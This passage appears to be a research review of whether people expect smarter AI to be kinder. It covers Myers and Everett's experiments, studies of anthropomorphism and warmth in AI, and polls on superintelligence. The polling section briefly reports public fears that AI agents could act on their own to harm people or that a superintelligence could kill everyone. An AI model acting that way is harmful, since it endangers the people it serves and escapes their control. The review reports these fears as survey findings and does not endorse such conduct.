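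The evidence for both falls is weak. Both were statistically significant, but Myers and Everett also compared how well the data fitted a real effect and no effect, and found little difference in either case. The evidence for the rises in the pilots was much stronger.

Making Tom more intelligent did not reliably change how dangerous participants rated him in Study 1a, and it raised their ratings in the later studies. The article says at one point that greater intelligence reduced fear of humans, but its supplementary tables do not support this.

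Myers and Everett explain the mixed results for AI by two opposing effects, whose balance could vary between studies. Greater intelligence makes an AI more capable of doing harm, but it also makes the AI seem to have better motives. They worry that this perceived goodwill partly reduces the alarm people would otherwise feel about a very capable AI. In Study 3, people who expected a larger gain in moral motivation expected a smaller increase in danger, but the link was weak, and the studies did not separately measure how much harm people thought the agent would be able to do.

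If goodwill reduces perceived danger, people should see an AI as less dangerous after learning that it has become far more moral. The morality versions of the experiments did not consistently find this. In Study 1b, where OmegaAI started out very low in morality, its danger rating fell from 5.39 to 4.11 after a breakthrough made it moral. But in Pilots C and D, where it had not started out as especially immoral, the same news left its danger rating at about 4, even though its morality rating rose by around two points. Perhaps participants took any breakthrough as a sign that the AI had become more powerful. In Pilot D, they also thought the "super moral" AI was much more intelligent than before, so the added power may have offset the added goodwill.

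The mixed results could also reflect different ideas of danger. An AI of very low intelligence might be dangerous because it makes mistakes, and a superintelligent one because nobody could stop it. A breakthrough that made OmegaAI superintelligent would then remove the first danger and add the second. The ratings fit this explanation fairly well. The less intelligent AI scored between 4.4 and 4.7 for danger in the main studies, where its intelligence was very low, but only about 4 in Pilots A, C and D, where danger ratings rose with intelligence. Study 3 is an exception, because participants expected OmegaAI to become more dangerous even though it began with very low intelligence.

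### Whether something else explains the moral ratings

A halo effect, in which a good overall impression of the AI raises ratings of its other traits, could raise moral ratings even if people had no specific belief about intelligence and morality. Myers and Everett argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. Their best evidence is that people did not rate the more intelligent AI as less dangerous, which a better overall impression should have led them to do. They also point out that intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation, while a halo effect might be expected to raise both equally.

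A weaker argument of theirs is that increasing an agent's morality affected its perceived intelligence more than the reverse, which a simple halo effect would not predict. In Study 1b this was true of Tom but not of OmegaAI. Making OmegaAI more moral raised its perceived intelligence by 0.99 points, and making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality by 1.11. A halo effect also doesn't have to affect every trait equally. The evidence is against a pure halo effect, but a halo could still account for some of the rise in moral motivation.

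Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The vignette in Study 1a ended by asking people what they expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence, which hints that intelligence is relevant to the questions. An augmentation design makes the purpose easier to guess because people answer the same questions twice, with only one thing changed in between. Study 3 is the most vulnerable to this effect because it asked how the breakthrough had affected each trait, although participants could answer that it had not.

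The effect was somewhat smaller when each participant saw only one description. Moral ratings of the AI differed by 0.94 points in Study 1a, compared with 1.11 in the corresponding augmentation study, and moral motivation differed by 1.26 points in Study 2a, compared with 1.75 in Study 2b. If the effect had come mainly from participants guessing what the researchers expected, it should have shrunk much more. Demand effects may therefore have inflated the augmentation results, but they are unlikely to have produced most of them. Even participants who saw one description had only the AI's intelligence to judge it by. People who also knew who had built an AI and how it had behaved might give its intelligence less weight.

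The wording of the questions also matters. A single question about how "moral" an agent is can mean several things, so the later studies asked three questions each about moral competence and moral motivation, and the result held. But one of the three motivation questions was about fairness, which included being unbiased and impartial, and people may expect that of a machine because it has nothing to gain. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more willing to have an AI check compliance with moral rules than make moral decisions. Those in the compliance group also mentioned more often, unprompted, that AI lacks ulterior motives. Someone could give an AI a high fairness score for that reason without thinking it cared about anybody.

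Participants might also have assumed that OmegaAI had well-meaning developers. Myers and Everett think this is unlikely to explain their results. The breakthrough in the augmentation studies improved only the AI's intelligence, and people made the same inference about Tom, who had no developers.

Their reply does not quite rule out the possibility. The vignettes never said what OmegaAI's goals were, so participants may have assumed that its designers had given it the goal of helping people. An AI that is better at achieving that goal would be more helpful, and someone might express this by rating it as more motivated to help. This inference relies on the designers' intentions, and it would be reasonable if the designers had succeeded in giving the AI that goal. Researchers could test this explanation by giving one AI helpful goals and another harmful ones, then making both more intelligent.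 Myers and Everett propose a similar experiment that varies intelligence and morality at the same time.

People might be taking a rule they have learned about humans and applying it to machines. Myers and Everett think this form of anthropomorphism is possible but hard to reconcile with the stronger effects for AI in some studies. They suggest asking about animals or hypothetical aliens to see how widely people apply the rule.

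### Real chatbots and other countries

All nine studies asked about imaginary agents, and people might respond differently to an AI they had used. The nearest comparison comes from Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They recruited participants in Los Angeles, mostly young adults, to chat with a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, they instructed the chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and of competence. Each of the 58 tried all nine combinations and rated each on seven-point scales.

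Participants rated the chatbot about 1.1 points warmer at medium competence than at minimal competence, averaged across the three levels of warmth. Raising competence from medium to maximal made no reliable difference. This is a halo effect, even though people compared several versions of the chatbot and rated warmth and competence together, which should have favoured compensation. More competence did not reliably make the chatbot seem more humanlike, so the extra warmth does not appear to depend on seeing it as more of a person.

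The study gives Myers and Everett only partial support. A chatbot told to be incompetent may give curt or careless answers, which would make it seem cold for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Warmth is also different from moral motivation, and a friendly manner is weak evidence of what an AI would do with real power. Perceived warmth did not increase beyond medium competence, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to more advanced systems. Users may stop seeing a more competent chatbot as warmer once it is good enough for their purposes, although a short conversation about biology also gives a highly capable model few chances to show what it can do.

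Myers and Everett found no evidence that people who know more about AI are less likely to assume that a smarter AI is more moral. Participants who said they were familiar with AI generally linked intelligence and morality about as much as everyone else. In Pilot C, they rated OmegaAI somewhat less moral after the breakthrough than less familiar participants did, but they did so whether it had become more intelligent or more moral. Some later studies also tested participants' knowledge with factual questions, such as which customer service tools use AI. These questions were too easy to distinguish experts from ordinary users, and in Study 2b most people got all of them right.

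The results come from one pair of researchers, who recruited participants in one country through one service. Their article appeared only in June 2026, and no independent replication seems to have followed yet. People elsewhere may connect intelligence and character differently, and there is evidence that reactions to AI vary between cultures. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that making a chatbot more humanlike consistently led people to anthropomorphize it more, but the same design choices could raise trust in some populations and lower it in others.

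## Studies of anthropomorphism and perceived warmth in AI

Myers and Everett's participants judged an invented AI from a few sentences about its intelligence. In daily life, people encounter AI as a voice, a chat window or an opponent in a game, and each gives some impression of its intentions. If an AI seems kind mainly because of its friendly, humanlike manner, making it more intelligent will not make it seem kinder unless its developers also make it more personable.

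### Why people see intentions in machines

*On seeing human*, by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, gives three reasons why people anthropomorphize more in some situations than in others. One is that people know far more about human minds than about how any machine works, so a human explanation comes to mind first when something behaves in a complicated way. Someone who learns that a thermostat just closes a circuit no longer needs to think that it wants the room to be warm, but few people have such a simple alternative explanation for a chatbot.

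Another reason people anthropomorphize is that they want to predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating an erratic machine as if it wanted something gives its user a way to guess what it will do next. *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies in which people anthropomorphized more when they had a stronger motive to understand an agent, for example because it seemed unpredictable. The last reason is that people want company. According to the theory, lonely people should be more inclined to see human qualities in their pets.

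These reasons explain why people would think that an AI has intentions, but not always why they would think the intentions are good. Someone struggling to predict a machine could just as well decide that it is spiteful. People who want company should be more inclined to see an AI as kind, since a hostile companion would give them little comfort. People who judge an AI by what they know of humans could see it as either kind or unkind, because people sometimes expect clever humans to be warmer and sometimes colder.

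People can also treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues began a series of experiments called "computers are social actors". *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* describes one in which people who were used to computers judged the machines' performance by the rules of human conversation. They gave more weight to a computer's praise when it was for another computer than when it was for itself. They also thought a computer was friendlier when it praised another computer than when it praised itself, and less friendly when it criticised another. When the computers used different voices, participants treated each voice as a separate individual.

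In a paper on computers as teammates, Nass and colleagues mention a related finding that people are polite to computers. People rated a computer more highly when it asked them about its own performance than when they answered the questions elsewhere. They did this even when the computer displayed only plain text, and they firmly denied it afterwards.

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) claimed that everyone responds socially to computers and that thinking about these responses does not stop them. Nass and Moon later argued that anthropomorphism cannot explain the responses, because participants applied social habits automatically and did not think the computer was human. If so, a questionnaire could miss part of how people respond to AI. A user might treat a chatbot as a well-meaning acquaintance while sincerely saying that it has no intentions.

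People's tendency to treat computers socially may have faded for familiar machines. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the early experiments and did not find the effect. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer treated computers socially, while older adults still did, especially those between 43 and 51. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, suggest that people who have spent years with interactive machines develop separate habits for dealing with them. If so, people might base their expectations of chatbots more on their experience with chatbots, which are usually polite, and less on their beliefs about clever humans.

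The experiments are mainly evidence about how a computer's manner affects how friendly it seems. A computer seemed friendlier because it praised another computer, even though its intelligence had not changed.

### Minds that think and minds that feel

People who think an AI has a mind must also judge what kind of mind it has. In an online survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that two dimensions accounted for the answers, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things like hunger, fear and pain, while agency covers self-control, planning, memory and thought.

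Agency included morality, but respondents were rating the capacity for moral action, not goodness. According to Kurt Gray, seeing agency in someone means believing that they can tell right from wrong and so can deserve punishment. This is closer to moral competence than to moral motivation, which may help explain why Myers and Everett found that a rise in intelligence increased expected moral competence more than expected moral motivation.

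Caring about others seems closer to experience, and people tend to think robots have little of that. Theriault and Young (2014) give the example of a robot that people see as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear. Such a robot could have elaborate plans and no sympathy for anyone. However, the survey's respondents, most of them at least moderately religious, saw God in much the same way, as capable of moral action but with little capacity for feeling. So people don't always take a lack of feeling as a sign of bad character.

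Agency and experience may not be the best description of how people think about minds. Bownds (2017) reproduces the abstract of a paper that reports four large studies and proposes three components instead: body, heart and mind. According to the abstract, agency and experience describe how people distinguish between beings, such as dogs and robots, but not how they divide up mental life itself. The heart consists of social emotions, and the mind of abilities to perceive and use information. People who think this way could easily imagine an AI that is very good at perceiving and using information but has no social emotions.

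A machine with feelings would not necessarily reassure people. The experiments in *Feeling robots and human zombies* suggest that humanlike robots can unsettle people because they seem able to feel, rather than because they seem able to plan and act.

### What makes an AI system seem warm

*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies, with 3,300 participants, of people's impressions of real and invented AI systems. The first three studies, with 30 people each, compared AI systems with ordinary tools that had similar uses. Participants attributed more intentions and more of "a mind of its own" to the AI systems than to the tools. They also expected to be more polite to the AI systems, but not more grateful.

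The researchers then asked 99 people to write freely about systems such as AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), Apple's assistant Siri, Netflix's film recommendations and self-driving cars. On average, 9.4% of the words concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. Another 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition, and again wrote more about competence than warmth. By contrast, studies of how people judge other people usually find that warmth comes first.

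A sixth study asked 154 people to rate the systems on five-point scales. The averages differed by the role that the system played:

| Type of system | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Game competitors | 3.65 | 2.66 |
| Virtual assistants | 3.68 | 3.11 |
| Recommender systems | 3.27 | 2.70 |

Participants rated virtual assistants, which help users rather than compete with them, 0.45 points warmer than game competitors, though they thought the two were almost equally competent. Across all the systems, people saw more warmth in those whose interests they thought matched their own, and more competence in those they thought had higher status or more autonomy, meaning the ability to act without human direction.

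McKee and colleagues used vignettes to test whether people see an AI as warmer when its interests seem closer to their own, and as more competent when it seems more autonomous. In one experiment, 901 people read about an AI whose designers had rewarded it either for helping people with their goals or for something else, such as winning games against them. Those who read about the helpful AI rated its interests as only slightly closer to their own (3.31 versus 3.15). People who saw the AI's interests as closer to their own did rate it as warmer, but the description they read had only a small effect on warmth. In the other experiment, 903 people rated an AI that could act without a prompt as more autonomous than one that had to wait for a prompt (3.42 versus 2.80), and people who rated the AI as more autonomous also rated it as more competent.

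The last study gave participants a reason to care about the answer. Each of 1,040 people played two rounds of a game for real money with an AI that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for the results of its actions. Both players received 10 tokens per round and chose how many to give away, and the researchers multiplied every gift by five:

tokens at the end of a round = 10 − tokens given + 5 × tokens received

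If both players gave everything, each finished with 50 tokens, and if neither gave anything, each kept 10. A player who kept everything while the other gave everything finished with 60. The pair earned the most when both gave everything, but each player could always earn more by giving less.

The researchers varied how closely the AI's rewards matched the participant's. In the first round, participants rated the AI's warmth at 3.08 when the match was high, 2.80 when it was moderate and 2.26 when it was low. After both rounds, when participants had seen what the AI gave them, its rewards explained much more of the variation in these ratings. Participants rated an AI that acted without waiting for a prompt as somewhat more competent (3.68) than one that waited (3.36). They gave more tokens in the first round to an AI that seemed warm, but its perceived competence made no reliable difference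 until the second round.

In McKee and colleagues' studies, people judged an AI's warmth largely by whose interests it served, and its competence partly by how independently it acted. This is a sensible way to judge, and it differs from inferring kindness from intelligence. The studies leave open whether people also make that inference, because the researchers did not vary intelligence directly or report whether seeming more competent made a system seem warmer. Most of the systems also predate today's chatbots, which talk to their users about almost anything.

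### What people compare AI to

People may reveal more about their impressions of AI when they describe it in their own words. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans online to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and told them that the aim was to learn how they thought about AI, not whether they were accurate. The researchers then removed answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790 metaphors.

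They sorted most of these into 20 groups, partly by computer and partly by hand. The most common compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Others included an assistant (8%), a child (4%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%).

The researchers used language models to score each metaphor for anthropomorphism, warmth and competence. For anthropomorphism, a model estimated whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" to replace "AI" in the sentence. Comparing AI to a teacher counts as anthropomorphic because "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, the researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured whether it was closer to words for qualities such as kindness or coldness, and ability or inability. This gave each metaphor a warmth score and a competence score,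 both between −1 and 1.

More anthropomorphic metaphors tended to be warmer. The correlation was about 0.45 across the averages of the 20 groups, but only 0.17 across individual metaphors. Anthropomorphism had no reliable correlation with competence across the groups, and a very slight negative one, −0.07, across individual metaphors. Comparisons to a friend were high in warmth and middling in competence, while comparisons to a search engine were high in competence and lower in warmth. Some metaphors didn't fit the pattern. Comparisons to a library scored well on both warmth and competence, though a library isn't a person, and comparisons to a thief were humanlike but cold.

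Over the study period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and perceived warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. Warmth rose as AI came to seem more like a person. If people simply inferred kindness from intelligence, warmth and competence should have risen or fallen together.

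The rise in perceived warmth as perceived competence fell is evidence against a simple link between the two, but people may still infer warmth from competence. Another factor, such as the conversational style of new products, could have raised warmth by more than the small drop in perceived competence lowered it. The researchers also surveyed different people each month, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. White participants made up about 74% of the sample in the first month but around 60% in many of the later ones, and participants of colour gave warmer metaphors on average. That change may have contributed to the rise in warmth, but it cannot explain the fall in perceived competence, since participants of colour also described AI as more competent.

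The warmth scores are also rough. The metaphor "Shoddy thief" scored positive, while a comparison to a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave scored negative. Percentage changes are hard to interpret on a scale centred on zero, where a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 would be an increase of 40%. A warm metaphor may also express gratitude for a useful product more than a view of what AI wants. One participant who compared AI to a deity wrote that such beings "lack the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair for most".

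Warmth and competence both predicted trust in AI about as strongly as frequency of use did. Demographic differences and AI use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for anthropomorphism, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Some overlap between warmth and trust was likely, because one of the three trust questions was whether AI would have a positive effect on most people, which is close to asking whether it is benevolent.

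### When ability makes a machine seem threatening

Greater ability can also make people more wary. In a 2016 experiment, Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues showed participants a video of either a very humanlike android or a more mechanical-looking humanoid robot. Some participants had heard that new robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks. Within this group, those who watched the android saw robots as more threatening and supported robotics research less than those who watched the humanoid robot. Participants who had heard nothing about the robots' abilities found robots similarly threatening whichever video they watched.

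In a 2017 study by Jakub Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck, people who watched a video of robots that could act autonomously saw robots as a greater threat to jobs, safety and human uniqueness than people who watched robots that could not. They were also more opposed to robotics research.

A human appearance can therefore make a very capable machine look like a rival instead of reassuring people. But people can feel threatened by a robot without thinking that it means harm. A worker could expect a robot to be perfectly considerate and still fear that it will take his job, much as Myers and Everett's participants could expect a smarter AI to be both more moral and more dangerous.

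In *Beyond the Machine*, the psychologists Curșeu and Radu (2026) propose that whether humanlike qualities lead people to accept or resist an AI depends on its autonomy. They call an AI assistive if it supports human decisions, as a chatbot or recommendation tool does, and autonomous if it makes decisions itself, as a self-driving car or an automated hiring system does. People expect a competent assistive AI to give better results, and they find a warm one pleasant to use. In an autonomous AI, the same competence may suggest that humans are inferior or replaceable, and the same warmth may look like fake empathy.

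This would explain why people welcome a capable assistant and fear a capable robot. However, their article is a review that offers propositions for others to test, and it has no new data. It also simplifies by treating assistive systems as collaborators and autonomous ones as more independent of human goals. McKee and colleagues varied autonomy separately from shared interests, and their results suggest that people can distinguish between them. The assistive and autonomous categories are also hard to apply to an AI agent that works alone on a user's request.

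People can like an AI less for seeming competent, even when it doesn't threaten anyone's job. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), participants played a game called Coins with AI agents that had learned to act either selfishly or generously. They preferred the generous agents, which they saw as warmer, but also agents that seemed less competent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, suggest that the participants may have associated competence with selfishness. The two were partly connected in this game, because a selfish agent could look skilled by taking more for itself.

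*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) introduced a travel-booking chatbot with one of four descriptions, chosen because earlier ratings placed them at different combinations of warmth and competence. A "trained professional travel assistant" was high on both, an "inexperienced teenager" was low on both, a "toddler" was warm but not competent, and a "shrewd travel executive" was competent but not warm. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, people generally preferred an AI whose description implied less competence. One possible reason is that a modest description sets expectations that the chatbot can exceed. People evidently find it easy to picture someone clever and cold, and a single word such as "shrewd" may be enough to suggest such a person.

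### Varying intelligence and manner separately

To find out whether perceived kindness comes from intelligence or manner, researchers need to change one while holding the other constant. Samson and Zaleskiewicz did something close to this with 400 Americans, who each played one round of a trust game with real money. Each participant had 10 tokens and could send any number to another player. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could then return any number of them.

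Participants read that the other player was a human or an AI agent, with a skill at the game of either 1 or 10 out of 10. They also read that this player was either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. Warmth mattered more than competence for trust in an AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. On average, participants sent 6.32 tokens to an AI partner and 3.47 to an AI opponent, a difference of 2.85. For humans, the difference was 1.46 (6.31 against 4.85). High skill raised the average only from 4.89 to 5.56 across humans and AIs together.

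Participants trusted a well-meaning AI as much as a well-meaning person, but were especially wary of an AI with its own interests. Landy and colleagues' work on clever people with bad goals suggests that a skilled opponent should seem less trustworthy than an unskilled one. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found no sign of this, but with about 50 people in each of eight conditions, they could easily have missed it. "Skill" was also ambiguous, because in this game it could mean being good at cooperating or good at keeping the money. They did not report whether the highly skilled players seemed friendlier, so the experiment shows how warmth and competence affect trust, but not whether competence makes a player seem warmer.

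In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated computer-generated male, female and neutral faces of AI managers, designed to look more or less competent. The two versions differed reliably in perceived warmth only when the face was male, so looking competent was not enough to make an AI seem warm.

Changing a machine's overall appearance can have a much larger effect. *Calm beats cute* compares four designs for a companion robot that helps people with breathing exercises. On average, participants rated an animal-like version at 4.12 for warmth, two humanlike versions at 4.00 and 3.91, and a machine-like version at 2.35. The difference between the animal-like and machine-like versions was very large (Cohen's d = 1.46). Since the animal-like version seemed as warm as the humanlike ones, perceived warmth may depend on looking like a friendly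 living thing rather than on looking human.

Curșeu and Radu describe four other experiments in which a more humanlike appearance made robots seem warmer but did not reliably make them seem more competent. They also cite a study in which an AI's perceived intelligence was the best predictor of how much people anthropomorphized it, ahead of its emotional intelligence and appearance. An AI that seems more intelligent might therefore also seem warmer, because it seems more like a person. But the evidence for this is mixed. Kadambi and colleagues found that more competent chatbots did not reliably seem more humanlike, and Cheng and colleagues found almost no link between competence and anthropomorphism.

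People also respond to signs of emotional understanding. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior*, surveyed 400 employees of eight highly digitalised Chinese companies three times, a month apart. Those who thought that AI could show empathy tended to see it as warmer a month later, especially if they thought it humanlike. This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the wording of the survey. One of the statements used to measure warmth was "An AI capable of empathy would be good-natured", which someone could accept without thinking that any existing AI is empathetic or good-natured.

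The clearest evidence that intelligence affects perceived warmth comes from the lower end of the competence range, where Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot seemed warmer when it was more competent. *The silicon service spectrum* reports a related pattern, in which chatbots of moderate competence seemed warmer than those of very high or very low competence.

In *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), participants rated language models as clearly more competent than humans but about equally warm. If greater competence reliably brought greater warmth, the models should have been rated warmer too, unless participants rated them lower for being machines. The earlier systems that McKee and colleagues studied, however, were mostly rated as competent and rather cold. One obvious difference is that language models can hold a friendly conversation.

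On balance, an AI's manner and the interests it appears to serve affect how kind it seems more than its intelligence does. Myers and Everett's results are compatible with this, because people in most of the other studies could also see a face, hold a conversation, watch what an AI did with its tokens or read whose interests it served. People who hear about a future superintelligence are more like Myers and Everett's participants, since they cannot yet observe its manner or conduct. Those who picture it as a more advanced version of a chatbot they like may expect it to be kind because they expect it to have the same manner, more than because of its intelligence.

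## Opinion polls on how very intelligent AI would behave

Myers and Everett's participants expected AI to become more moral as it became more intelligent, but pollsters asking the public about very intelligent AI mostly find worry. On 1–4 December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how a superintelligence would treat people. Of these, 15% thought it would treat people well, 42% thought it would treat them poorly, and 43% gave neither answer.

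This poll question is the closest to the subject, but it is now three years old. AI has changed a great deal since then, and no pollster appears to have repeated the question in 2025 or 2026. Pollsters have recently asked instead whether AI is dangerous, whether people trust its ethical decisions and whether it does more harm than good.

In the same survey, YouGov asked people how comfortable they were with the idea of AI at three levels of intelligence:

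| Intelligence of the AI | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Below the average human | 47% | 38% |
| Human level | 37% | 50% |
| Above the average human | 26% | 60% |

This comparison is the closest these polls come to an experiment on intelligence. The share who were comfortable fell by 21 percentage points between the least and the most intelligent AI. If people were reassured by the idea that a smarter AI might be kinder, other concerns outweighed it. One was probably work, since 57% thought human-level AI would be bad for workers. Americans are similarly wary. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

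### Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone

Pollsters have also asked Americans whether AI could wipe out humanity, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Between 29 May and 1 June, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 US adult citizens whether they agreed that "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die." Half disagreed, 28% were not sure and 22% agreed, including 7% who agreed strongly. YouGov adapted the statement from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky but did not name him in the survey.

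Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a similar figure from a poll taken on almost the same dates, in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. About two months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found that 45% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, while 38% were not. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, in which 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

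These results can all be right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned about it, but would not call it likely and would reject the statement that everyone will die. Warnings about rogue AI agents preceded the September poll and may also have raised its figure. That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

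The half who disagreed with Yudkowsky's statement did not necessarily expect a superintelligence to be kind. Agreeing meant accepting that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, so someone who expected it to rule humanity cruelly should have disagreed too. People who think that AI will remain a tool, or that developers will make it safe, should also have disagreed.

### Trust in AI's ethical judgement

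The Economist/YouGov poll also asked people whether they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Three-quarters said no, 7% said yes and 17% were not sure. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) notes that more than 70% of Democrats, Republicans, men and women said no.

Weimer also writes that three-quarters of Americans think AI is "incapable" of making ethical decisions, but the poll question does not support that. A person could think AI able to find the right answer and still not want it to have the final say. People feel this way even about medicine, where the questions are more factual. An earlier Quinnipiac University poll with the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, and 81% wanted both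 the AI and a human.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't let people express partial trust. Two months earlier, YouGov had run a poll that offered four degrees of trust. In that poll, 23% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all. People with moderate trust may have answered "no" or "not sure" to the yes-or-no question.

More people (32%) trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 47% trusted it that much to provide accurate information. This fits the suspicion that Myers and Everett's question about fairness raised the scores for moral motivation.

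The same YouGov poll contains a rough test of whether people expect AI's moral judgement to improve as the technology does. Respondents compared AI with professionals at various tasks, both as it is now and as they expect it to be in ten years. The share who thought AI was worse at driving cars fell from 54% for now to 41% for ten years from now. For complex ethical decisions, the share fell only from 58% to 56%, the smallest fall among all the tasks at which at least 40% thought AI was worse today. The share who said "much worse" for ethical decisions stayed at 36%.

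This fits poorly with Myers and Everett's finding that people expect a more intelligent AI to know more about right and wrong. However, YouGov did not tell respondents that AI would be far more intelligent in ten years, and only 54% thought that it was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. The question also compared AI with professionals, and an AI could get much better at ethics and still be worse than they are. The result is still some evidence that people don't automatically assume a more intelligent AI would have better moral judgement. If they did, more of them should have expected its ethical decisions to improve along with its driving.

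Some of the distrust may come from a belief that AI has no inner life. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 83% agreed that AI feels neither joy nor pain and does not know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. YouGov took this statement from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, again without telling respondents the source. It is hard to know what people conclude from it, since an AI without feelings would lack hatred and greed as well as the sympathy that could restrain it. The statement also concerns today's AI, and in YouGov's earlier poll 40% thought that some AI systems were already conscious or eventually would be.

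Most people who distrust today's AI do not see it as superhuman. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 43% said AI thinks and reasons worse than humans, 21% said about the same and 17% said better. Their distrust may therefore come more from AI's mistakes than from its character, and it is uncertain how much of it would carry over to a superintelligence.

### General attitudes and other countries

In broader polls about AI, negative views also outnumber positive ones in the United States and Britain. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% think it does more good than harm. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 41% of a representative sample of 2,000 British people were afraid of AI. In the same poll, 24% agreed that AI was positive for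 humanity and 39% disagreed.

Answers like these reflect the effects people expect from AI more than the character they expect it to have. The British survey was largely about employment, and 57% of the public thought AI would destroy far more jobs than it created. A well-behaved AI could put people out of work as easily as a badly behaved one. People may also dislike the future AI companies promise, even if everything goes to plan. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia appealing.

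Gallup's polls show little sign that people like AI more as they come to see it as more capable. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Yet the share who thought AI did more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, when it was 40%. Other factors, such as worries about jobs, could have offset any growth in goodwill.

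Differences between age groups are harder to interpret. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 48% of adults under 45 thought AI reasoned at least as well as humans, compared with 31% of older adults. The younger group was also more likely to expect AI to affect their own lives positively (45% compared with 31%). This is consistent with people who think AI is smarter also thinking better of it. But Gallup found that adults under 30 were especially negative, with 47% saying AI does more harm than good. Young people also use AI differently and face a different job market, so neither comparison isolates the effect of perceived intelligence.

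Experience with AI doesn't consistently reassure people either. In a March Economist/YouGov poll, people who had not used AI were especially pessimistic (YouGov, 2026). Of those who had seen others use it but never used it themselves, 62% expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. But according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August 2026, compared with half of all Americans. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, at 50%, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

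People in some other countries are more hopeful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos, carried out in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Of 23,216 adults, 59% said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous, so at least 11% said both. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. British and American polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion, although Ipsos asked only about products, so its survey cannot show whether people in Asia expect a superintelligence to treat them well.

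### How the polls fit with the experiments

YouGov asked people what they expected overall from a superintelligence, while Myers and Everett measured how much people's expectations changed when an AI became more intelligent. The two measures can give opposite results.

Take a hypothetical person who rates today's AI 2 out of 7 for morality and a superintelligence 3 out of 7. An experiment would record the difference:

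change = rating of the smarter AI − rating of the less intelligent AI = 3 − 2 = +1

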